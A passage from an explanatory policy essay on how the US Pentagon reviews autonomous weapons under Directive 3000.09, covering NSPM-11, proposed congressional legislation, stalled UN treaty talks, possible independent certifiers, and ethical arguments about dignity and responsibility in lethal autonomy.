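Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if the military does not intend them to act autonomously in any mode. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, or that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. The last exempt group is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

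The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023 and may be broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without a senior official having approved the cannon, because tanks count as equipment even though they usually have people inside. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, pointed to another change in the same revision. It lets a weapon defend a base remotely over a network, so nobody on the spot may be able to step in if the network fails.

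The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, and intentions can change more easily than hardware. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the decision to attack was left to an operator. Such a weapon may be able to act autonomously even though the rules treat it as semi-autonomous. The directive forbids commanders to use it autonomously without approval, but in practice the two uses are separated by an order and perhaps a software setting.

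Even an honest commander could have trouble locating the boundary. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If each drone then searches for tanks that probably belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the soldiers or the drones chose those targets.

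When a weapon does need senior review, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the requirement "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the officials who would normally sign can request the waiver. It covers the senior review and the conditions that the officials would have verified, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Under a waiver, three senior officials therefore do not have to look at the test results and agree that they are good enough.

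Section 1061 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver under Directive 3000.09 or any successor to it. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

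The notice comes after the decision and cannot stop it. Section 1061 also doesn't require a notice when officials decide that a weapon is exempt. That omission may matter more, since the directive only requires officials to document that decision. Other laws fill part of this gap. The Congressional Research Service lists a duty to tell the committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, and a duty to report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 now requires the annual reports to cover legal reviews as well.

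### Little sign of use

In 2019, when the directive was seven years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Some time before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that nobody in the department had yet triggered the complete process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

Since then the Pentagon has disclosed less. In January 2023 campaigners against autonomous weapons asked about past use of the review, and officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The latest public count therefore appears to be zero, and it is almost four years old, if not older. Just Security found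 no reports that American forces had fielded an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but it found no official denial either.

Several things could explain why no weapon had gone through senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Many of the most advanced programmes were still experiments, which senior review does not cover. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department read the old directive as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to autonomous weapons, and Scharre said it never explained whom to approach or how to begin. If those problems kept people from seeking review, the directive had worked more like a ban than a review.

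Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". That may be a fair description of the policy's text, but there are no known cases of a weapon going through the review, so the public cannot tell whether these officials would turn down one that a service badly wanted. Replacing Anthropic's restriction with the senior review would mean relying on a procedure in which officials may never have had to make a hard decision.

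### The memorandum of June 2026

The procedure may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must "respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum does not specify which parts of the senior review, if any, are such barriers.

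The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update without releasing it, since the memorandum does not require publication. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules, but nobody outside the government can be sure it is still in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He warned that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident on an ally's soil so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. He asked how the new directive would guard against this, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who in the Pentagon's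 new autonomous warfare group was working on civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June and had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

Frequent review is sensible in itself. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. The 2023 revision came more than a decade after the original. An annual review could tighten the rules as well as loosen them, for instance by setting the reliability thresholds that the 2023 text leaves for later.

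NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sums this up as a demand for no "kill switches". As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year for reasons such as testing or an urgent operation, but must report it to two of the president's assistants.

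Under this rule a company can still refuse to sell a model, but it cannot sell one and keep a hidden means of stopping it. A refusal that the company trained into the model is a harder case, because the model would decline the task even if the company does nothing after delivery. That sort of failure worried the D.C. Circuit majority, and the rule's wording seems broad enough to cover it. Safety filters that the government has agreed to are easier to defend, because the White House describes the rule as a ban on changes made "without prior approval".

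Suppose a company learns from its other customers that its model misidentifies vehicles in snow. Under the rule, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a repair, but it could not withdraw the model or install the repair on its own authority. There is a reasonable military argument for this, since a sudden update during a battle could be more dangerous than a known fault. But it means that the Pentagon has to be willing to act when a vendor reports a fault in its weapons.

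NSPM-11 defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and orders rigorous testing of AI systems across the national security agencies. It also calls for standard test methods within 120 days and for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The test methods and range could produce much better evidence than either Anthropic or the Pentagon has now, but they also need testers.

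### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, exists to find out whether weapons work before troops rely on them. Under Directive 3000.09, it oversees the development of standards for realistic trials, approves test plans for major programmes, and judges whether autonomous weapons on its oversight list have met the standards.

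Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that changes Hegseth ordered in May 2025 cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office, and that some remaining staff now cover more programmes, or kinds of warfare in which they lack expertise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the cuts also affected the officers who assess individual weapons. The GAO said the testing office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the limits on staff continue, and warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

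New weapons that are bought quickly are especially likely to go without the office's oversight. In February 2026 it was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast purchasing routes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes. The testing rules of Directive 3000.09 still apply to an autonomous weapon on a fast route, but in most such programmes the service that wants the weapon would run the tests without the independent office checking them.

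In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) covers another GAO report, from October 2026, and writes that, by officials' own account, AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. Directive 3000.09 incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, so loose compliance elsewhere is a reason to doubt that the directive alone would keep an unreliable model out of a weapon.

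Two memos from the autumn show how Hegseth wants officials to think about delay. The first, dated 28 September, covered weapons that protect American bases and infrastructure from drones. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, he told reviewers to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. He also ordered a single process for approving the connection of tested systems to military networks, which would take days or weeks instead of months. The counter-drone task force was to keep a shared store of hazard assessments for safety reviews, which could save time without lowering any standard.

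A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must now record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Services must also send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's top lawyers through the task force's legal adviser.

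Neither memo is known to change Directive 3000.09. A weapon that shoots down drones over a base, with an operator supervising, would often be exempt from senior review anyway. The urgency is also real, since drones have repeatedly flown over American bases without permission. Still, an official who blocks a doubtful weapon now creates a record of having caused a risk, and Vincent describes no similar record for an official who approves one. If this practice spread to autonomous weapons generally, it would put pressure on officials whose job sometimes requires them to reject a weapon.

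The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for its drone forces, and wants it in initial operation by 1 October 2027. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, its planners are seeking purchasing powers from Congress and wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation. The 2023 directive names the organisations that must test autonomous weapons, mainly the military services, the special operations command and the defence agencies. An update to the directive would have to state whether a new command that buys its own drones has the same duty.

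### What other vendors have accepted

Most of the Pentagon's other AI suppliers seem to have already left the decision to the armed forces, which was the aim of Hegseth's January order on any lawful use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the order also implied a reassessment of the Pentagon's earlier restraints. The OpenAI and Google agreements do mention autonomous weapons, but their effect depends on how one reads Directive 3000.09.

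OpenAI's ban applies only where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control, but Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement, which need not mean manual control. On a strict reading, the directive may therefore not trigger the ban. OpenAI could reply that a rule requiring appropriate human judgement, with time limits and a way to break off an attack, is a kind of human control. The ban would then restrict much more, but the Pentagon would still apply the directive.

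Supplying models only through the cloud, as OpenAI does, may not keep them out of autonomous weapons. CSIS argues that the decision to attack is moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones, combines their sensor data and assigns their targets. Such software could run on a distant server as long as the radio links held. CSIS wants the updated directive to define this software as an autonomous weapon in its own right, because officials still tend to apply the current definition to the drone or missile.

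Google's reported terms mention only "appropriate" human control, and if the Pentagon judged its own oversight appropriate, Google would apparently have no contractual way to challenge that judgment. For these two vendors, Directive 3000.09 already serves most of the purpose that Anthropic intended for its own restriction.

### The customer as judge

On paper, the directive covers all three of Amodei's conditions. It requires reliability tests, trained people to oversee the weapon, and guardrails that limit time and area. It also specifies who decides and when more precisely than Anthropic's restriction does, because it names the officials and the two points at which they must agree.

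Applied strictly, it might even keep today's frontier models out of weapons. It calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", with transparency appropriate to the harm an error could cause. The government has described Claude and its rivals as black boxes. An official could reasonably refuse to approve a weapon that chose its targets with such a model, however well it scored in trials, but another could decide that a good interface and a log of the model's decisions were transparent enough.

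The main objection is that the Pentagon would be judging its own purchase. A service that has spent years and billions on a drone wants to field it, and everyone who signs the senior review works under the same secretary. Emil Michael's position is a particularly clear example. As under secretary for research and engineering, he negotiated with Anthropic over its restrictions. Under the 2023 directive he is also one of the three people who approve an autonomous weapon for development, and he oversees the standards for its developmental tests. In 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office into his organisation, where a senior official of that office says it can work faster, according to Federal News Network's *CDAO’s Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026). That office also has a seat on the working group that advises on senior reviews.

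Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This goes too far, because a government can refuse to let a supplier set its rules and still have good rules of its own. The cuts to the test office are better evidence for the same worry, because they weaken one of the Pentagon's own safeguards.

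The Pentagon replies that people remain in charge. A defence official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. The Department of Defense also stressed, when it issued the 2023 directive, that all weapons go through extensive testing and that senior review is an additional check.

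The reply may be right that a human currently approves every target, but the directive does not require it. If a human approved every target, there would be no fully autonomous weapons and no need for a senior review. Human approval also does not always prevent mistakes. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility. The strike drew attention to the military's use of Claude and other models to help identify targets, although the reported cause was old data, not a model's error.

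Making a commander responsible for a weapon's accidents does not establish beforehand that the weapon works. A commander can accept full responsibility for a drone without knowing how often it mistakes a bus for a tank. The prospect of blame gives commanders a reason to find out, and the risk of losing bases, which Gallego warns about, gives the whole department another. These incentives are strongest when a failure would hurt American troops or anger an ally. They are weaker when the likely victims are civilians in an enemy country, who cannot vote in American elections and whose deaths may be hard to verify.

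The Pentagon could fairly answer that Anthropic is also judging its own product, with less information about war and no written procedure. If the choice were only between the two procedures, the Pentagon's would be better. But the senior review is a policy, and the people it restrains can waive or rewrite it. The secretary doesn't control a vendor's refusal, which is why it angered him and why it has some value as a check. If Anthropic dropped its restriction and relied on the directive, the Pentagon could later relax the directive, leaving the company with no restriction in its contract.

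Horowitz, who knows the directive well, is not very worried about what the Pentagon will do to it. But he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by requiring by law that humans be central to decisions about the use of force.

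## The case for a decision by law or by an outside body

A statute of the kind Horowitz suggested would take part of the decision away from the company and the Pentagon, which have a stake in it as seller and buyer. Most countries don't let interested parties decide whether a dangerous product is safe. For example, a drug company can't approve its own drug, and neither can a hospital that is eager to use it.

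The decision also involves both values and facts, which this proposal would assign to different bodies. A legislature would write the condition for lifting the restriction, including how many mistakes are tolerable, in which places and against which targets. Elected legislators have the best claim to make that value judgment because it means weighing civilians' lives against soldiers'. An independent body would check the trials and certify whether a particular drone meets the condition, because the best judge of that factual question is someone competent who gains nothing from either answer.

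A law would also fix problems with the other two arrangements. It would bind every vendor, so the Pentagon could not avoid the restriction by changing suppliers. The secretary of defence could not waive or rewrite it unless Congress let him. It could also specify what evidence would count towards ending the restriction and when someone must review that evidence, which Anthropic has not done.

### The Senate committee's draft

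No such law exists, but Congress has considered provisions that resemble part of it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to send the full Senate its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists two relevant sections, one on policy for autonomous weapons and AI purchases and one on human oversight of the use of force.

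The draft would turn the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's directive but specifies that a human operator must be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must also send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

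These additions could matter a lot for a weapon that runs on a frontier model. It is easy to log that the model chose a particular truck, but much harder to log why if the model is a black box. Supervision is also difficult when an enemy jams the radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting a fully autonomous drone. The effect would depend largely on whether the law required supervision throughout an attack or only a design that permits it.

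The officials who now conduct the senior review would presumably still make the decisions, since the draft codifies their process. They would base them on testing and evaluation under criteria in the statute. The Pentagon's test office would have to ensure that the weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. This standard is close to the directive's and specifies no failure rate. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

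The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the provision gives no expiry date, and a statute without one stays in force until Congress changes it. The draft would therefore create a standing rule under which officials could approve one weapon and refuse another, rather than a restriction that lapses when models improve.

The main gain would be permanence. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the language would effectively override Trump's order to update Directive 3000.09. That is true of whatever the statute spells out, but the word "appropriate" would still leave officials a lot of discretion. The draft could also strengthen the ban in OpenAI's contract, since a legal duty to provide for manual control looks more like a requirement of human control than the directive does.

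The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful part of the draft for judging reliability, because near misses are more common than disasters and reveal many of the same faults. Airlines have learned much from them. But the Pentagon would be collecting reports about its own weapons, and the repository's value would depend on who else could read them.

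Some uses would be banned whatever the test results. The draft would bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Congress would treat surveillance much as Amodei did, as unacceptable however good the models become, while leaving autonomous weapons open to approval. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

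### Rival bills and existing law

The committee's language mostly follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft, along with substantial parts of another bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly then voted against the whole act because of its cost and the president's conduct of the war with Iran. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also had their own proposals. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would have gone further on nuclear weapons by keeping AI out of targeting as well as launch decisions, but the committee did not adopt that ban.

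By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence act, but the Senate's version was still a committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes the House bill as requiring updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, an approach that would leave more to the Pentagon than the Senate's. The Senate's rules will take effect only if they survive negotiations between the two chambers and become law. Any of these bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and need a new sponsor.

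Congress has already legislated on a related problem. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) analyse in *The NDAA*, requires the Pentagon to form a team, led by the head of its AI office, to assess the AI models it uses. The team must set performance standards and testing procedures by June 2027; the act itself sets no minimum performance level. The team must then finish assessing major systems by January 2028 and disband at the end of 2030.

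A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and systems still in research or testing do not count. Under this law, a model that helps a hundred thousand officials write memos would need an assessment, but one that picks targets for a single drone unit might not. The directive's testing rules would still apply to the targeting model. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

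The same act created a committee of senior officials to prepare a policy for advanced AI, including guardrails that keep appropriate decisions with humans. The committee must report by 31 January 2027 and ends that December. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and by the end of June there was no public sign that it had met. Congress has required the Pentagon to prepare this policy and to report waivers of Directive 3000.09, but has so far avoided setting the standard itself.

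A number in a statute could be out of date before the next defence act. Legislators could instead require an autonomous weapon to harm civilians no more often than trained soldiers with the same mission, and leave a technical body to design trials to test whether it does. They could also make the rule expire after, say, three years, so that Congress would have to look at the evidence before renewing it. But a deadlocked Congress could then end a sensible restriction by failing to vote.

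Legislators have some conflicts of interest too. Many represent districts with arms factories, and AI companies spend money on elections. But legislators debate in public, answer to voters, and have differing interests.

### The treaty negotiations

A treaty could bind many armies to the same rule. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

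The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. On testing and legal review, they have largely restated what states should already do. The eleven guiding principles they adopted in 2019 repeat the duty to review new weapons, found in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and call for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. The principles set no maximum failure rate and don't assign anyone to check a state's tests.

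By 2015, some governments had proposed national reviews as a response to autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, replied in a 2016 briefing that only states considering such weapons would review them. It said other countries would have no formal way to object and might never learn that a review had happened. The group wanted states to share their methods, but argued that without an agreed limit, each state would still make its own decisions.

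At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most governments wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the meeting. The leading proposal would have had states negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.

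*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. Under one heavily qualified sentence, the protocol would mostly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

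The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only at the end whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules.

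The Swiss view is hard to share if the aim is to have an outside body judge weapons. The experts might produce good language on testing, but either Russia or the United States could veto a binding version. Even a binding protocol might well leave each state to test its own weapons. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the CCW has no international inspectorate, and nothing in the new mandate is known to provide for one. States that want more could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the main military powers, as Løvold recommends. That treaty would not bind the Pentagon, so Congress is the realistic source of a legal limit on American weapons.

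### Who could be the judge

If Congress wrote a condition into law, someone would have to decide when a weapon met it. Several organisations already test frontier models, but none is publicly known to have judged whether a weapon was fit for use.

The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government's technology department. It has tested models from leading American companies, sometimes before their release, but it relies on voluntary agreements for access and has no legal power to demand a model or block one. It works with British defence scientists and is used to handling secrets, but it has no right to examine a classified American weapon. The Pentagon could invite it to help, but it is hard to imagine Congress giving even a close ally the final say over American weapons.

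The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a more plausible choice. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and Congress funds it. It too tests companies' models by agreement and cannot stop a release or a military deployment. The Trump administration gave the centre its present name in June 2025 and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, and to work with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies on methods. To judge weapons, the centre would need a much wider mandate that included a right to classified trial data.

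The centre is independent of the Pentagon but not of the president, who can dismiss the secretaries of both departments. If its scientists found that a drone the president wanted was unreliable, the commerce secretary could overrule them or delay the finding. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the scientists' director a fixed term and requiring the centre to send its findings straight to the armed services committees.

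METR, a non-profit organisation in California, is further from government. It measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, mostly in software and research. Donations fund its work, and it says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. It sees what a company agrees to show it and has no right to enter a classified programme. It can embarrass a developer by publishing a bad result, but it has no power to block anything.

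Private evaluators can move quickly and hire people whom a government salary would not attract. However, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason not to offend that company, even if the company doesn't pay it. The evaluator's experience may also not transfer well to weapons, because a model's success at repairing software is very weak evidence that it can recognise an ambulance through smoke.

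Civil aviation regulators have the powers that all of these organisations lack. In the United States, a manufacturer cannot put a new type of airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA must also approve major changes, and it can ground a whole fleet. It has a legal right to the manufacturer's technical data. Taxes on tickets and fuel provide much of its budget, while manufacturers pay for their own test flights. Under its safety standard, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

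If weapons were regulated this way, none could be deployed without a certificate. Installing a new AI model in a drone would count as a design change and need fresh approval, and the regulator could ground every drone of that type after a run of bad incidents. However, military aircraft are outside the FAA's normal certification, and the services judge the airworthiness of their own planes. So even in aviation, there is no American example of a civilian regulator with a veto over a combat weapon.

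Certification can also fail when the regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on bad sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. FAA officials had not fully understood how powerful that software had become during development. An AI regulator that borrowed its experts from Anthropic or the Pentagon could easily make the same kind of mistake, and a frontier model is much harder to understand than the software in that plane.

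States could also learn from other civil regulators without setting up one as large as the FAA. Article 36 and Harvard's human rights clinic compared weapons reviews with British and European rules on nuclear power, medicines, pesticides and less-lethal police weapons. They found that weapons reviewers could benefit from examining a product in several phases, reopening the review automatically when evidence of harm appears, and having an independent body enforce compliance.

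The best judge would probably be a new body, or a much stronger version of the Commerce Department's centre. It would need its own budget, staff with security clearances, the right to attend trials and order more, and the power to withhold a certificate. Sweden gives its weapons reviews to a delegation independent of the armed forces, so some separation from the buyer is possible.

### Secrecy, delay and rivals

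The Pentagon would object that outsiders cannot safely see how its weapons fail. If a report revealed that a drone overlooked tanks under a certain kind of netting, enemies would use that netting. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but outsiders who kept such details secret could still judge the weapons independently. Since 1988 the United States has had a Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency outside the Energy Department whose experts have security clearances and examine safety at the plants that make nuclear weapons. The energy secretary has to respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them. A similar board for autonomous weapons could publish only its verdict and a general description of the conditions it covered. The public would have to take the verdict on trust, but would have better reason to trust it than if it came from the Pentagon, which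 buys the weapons.

Delay is a harder problem, because AI companies release new models several times a year, while the assessment team that Congress created has until 2028 to finish its first major reviews. Armed forces that waited for every model to be certified might always be fighting with old software. Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may be right about a model that drafts supply orders. But weapons that choose their own targets are a small and unusually dangerous part of military AI, and Congress could require certification only for them.

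The judge could also certify a weapon in stages, perhaps first for attacks on warships in open sea and much later for attacks in towns. An older certified model could stay in service while its successor went through trials. Congress could give the judge a deadline, but it would have to specify what happens if the judge misses it. It would be better to treat a missed deadline as a refusal, with a narrow exception for emergencies that ends after a few months, because the government would then have a reason to pay for enough testers. If a missed deadline counted as approval, a government could get its weapons approved by giving the judge too few staff.

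Rivals will not wait for the United States to certify its weapons before deploying their own. Russia already has a drone that can reportedly attack without a radio link, and it has just helped to block a treaty that might have restrained it. If such drones work well, American soldiers could die while a board in Washington asks for more trials. Defenders of an outside judge can reply that an enemy's drone doesn't make an American one more reliable, that an unreliable drone may attack its own side, and that weapons whose operators choose the targets would need no certificate. These replies are sound, but soldiers could still die because of the delay. A legislature that sets the condition might reasonably accept a higher failure rate in a war for national survival than in a raid.

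Critics are also probably right to doubt that civilians who test chatbots can judge a weapon at present. But an independent board could hire retired officers, much as the FAA employs test pilots, and could use military ranges as long as it chose the trials itself. Existing weapons reviewers may also lack expertise. Article 36 noted in 2016 that the known review teams consisted largely of lawyers, who may not understand complex technical systems.

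Another reason a judge would need to know how armies work is that many failures do not begin in the model. The strike on the Iranian girls' school, which killed 175 people, is an example. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, blamed Claude less than Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, and the officials behind it. A laboratory that tested only the model could have rated it highly and missed the outdated database. An outside judge would have to examine the whole chain, from the maps and databases to the orders that a unit gives its drones, and the Pentagon would find that much more intrusive than a test of someone else's software.

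## The case that no test result should end the restriction

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would keep the restriction whatever the test results, whereas a company, an army or an independent board could let good enough results end it. In March 2026 fourteen scholars, writing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They agreed that current models are too unreliable to choose targets, but added that they would oppose autonomous weapons on principle, "even if shown to be perfectly reliable".

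Philosophers and lawyers have argued that no test result should end the restriction, citing the dignity of the people killed, the responsibility of those who kill them, and the judgement that the laws of war demand. But some of these arguments themselves depend on reliability.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines lack both morality and mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. A year earlier the philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that a human must deliberate before anyone takes a life, and he drew on the idea of due process in court. In outline, the argument is:

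1. Killing a person, even an enemy soldier who is a lawful target, is permissible only if somebody has considered that this is a person and that there is good enough reason for the death.
2. A machine cannot consider this, because it does not understand what a person or a death is.
3. A fully autonomous weapon kills people whom no human has considered.
4. Using one against people is therefore wrong, even if it only ever kills lawful targets.

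This argument does not depend on the failure rate. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert's complaint that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The complaint would apply equally to a drone that never made a mistake. Most people have a similar intuition about courts, and would not want a machine to pass death sentences even if it condemned fewer innocent people than juries do.

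The first premise is the hardest to defend, because war is already full of killing that nobody considers so closely. A gunner who shells coordinates twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the people there. Asaro could answer that someone at least chose the target. But a commander who studies an enemy unit in a valley and then sends a drone to hunt it has also chosen a target, though a less specific one. It is hard to explain why that difference would make the drone's killing an insult to human dignity when the gunner's is an ordinary act of war.

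Machines that already choose targets also pose a problem for the argument from dignity. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, discussed anti-tank mines in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). A modern mine can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and some count the vehicles passing over them and explode only once a whole column is in the minefield. Sparrow finds it "hard to get too worried about that", and easier to see something wrong with a model like Claude choosing targets. But a tank has a crew, and a mine is no more able than Claude to consider the people it kills, so if the model is worse, dignity alone does not explain why.

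### Responsibility

Sparrow's best-known argument is about blame. In a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*, he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked who would be guilty of the crime.

1. An army may kill in war only if there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the weapon's limits and could not have foreseen this choice.
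3. The officer who launched the weapon is not responsible, because the weapon chose the target and the officer could not control or predict the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. An army may therefore not use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear full responsibility for what they do. Human Rights Watch adds that the opacity of AI systems would make it hard to hold individual operators or developers accountable.

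The premise about the officer gets weaker as testing improves, because better evidence about a weapon makes it fairer to blame the person who used it. Suppose trials show that a drone attacks the wrong target in two flights out of a hundred over open desert. An officer who launches fifty of them there should expect about one such attack and has knowingly taken that risk, like an officer who fires artillery shells that sometimes fall short.

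Sparrow's comments on a recent case support the same view. In August 2026 the New York Times reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine. Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous because, on his reading, people had decided that it would attack gas cylinders, picked the service station and launched the drone towards it. A court could hold the people who made those decisions responsible.

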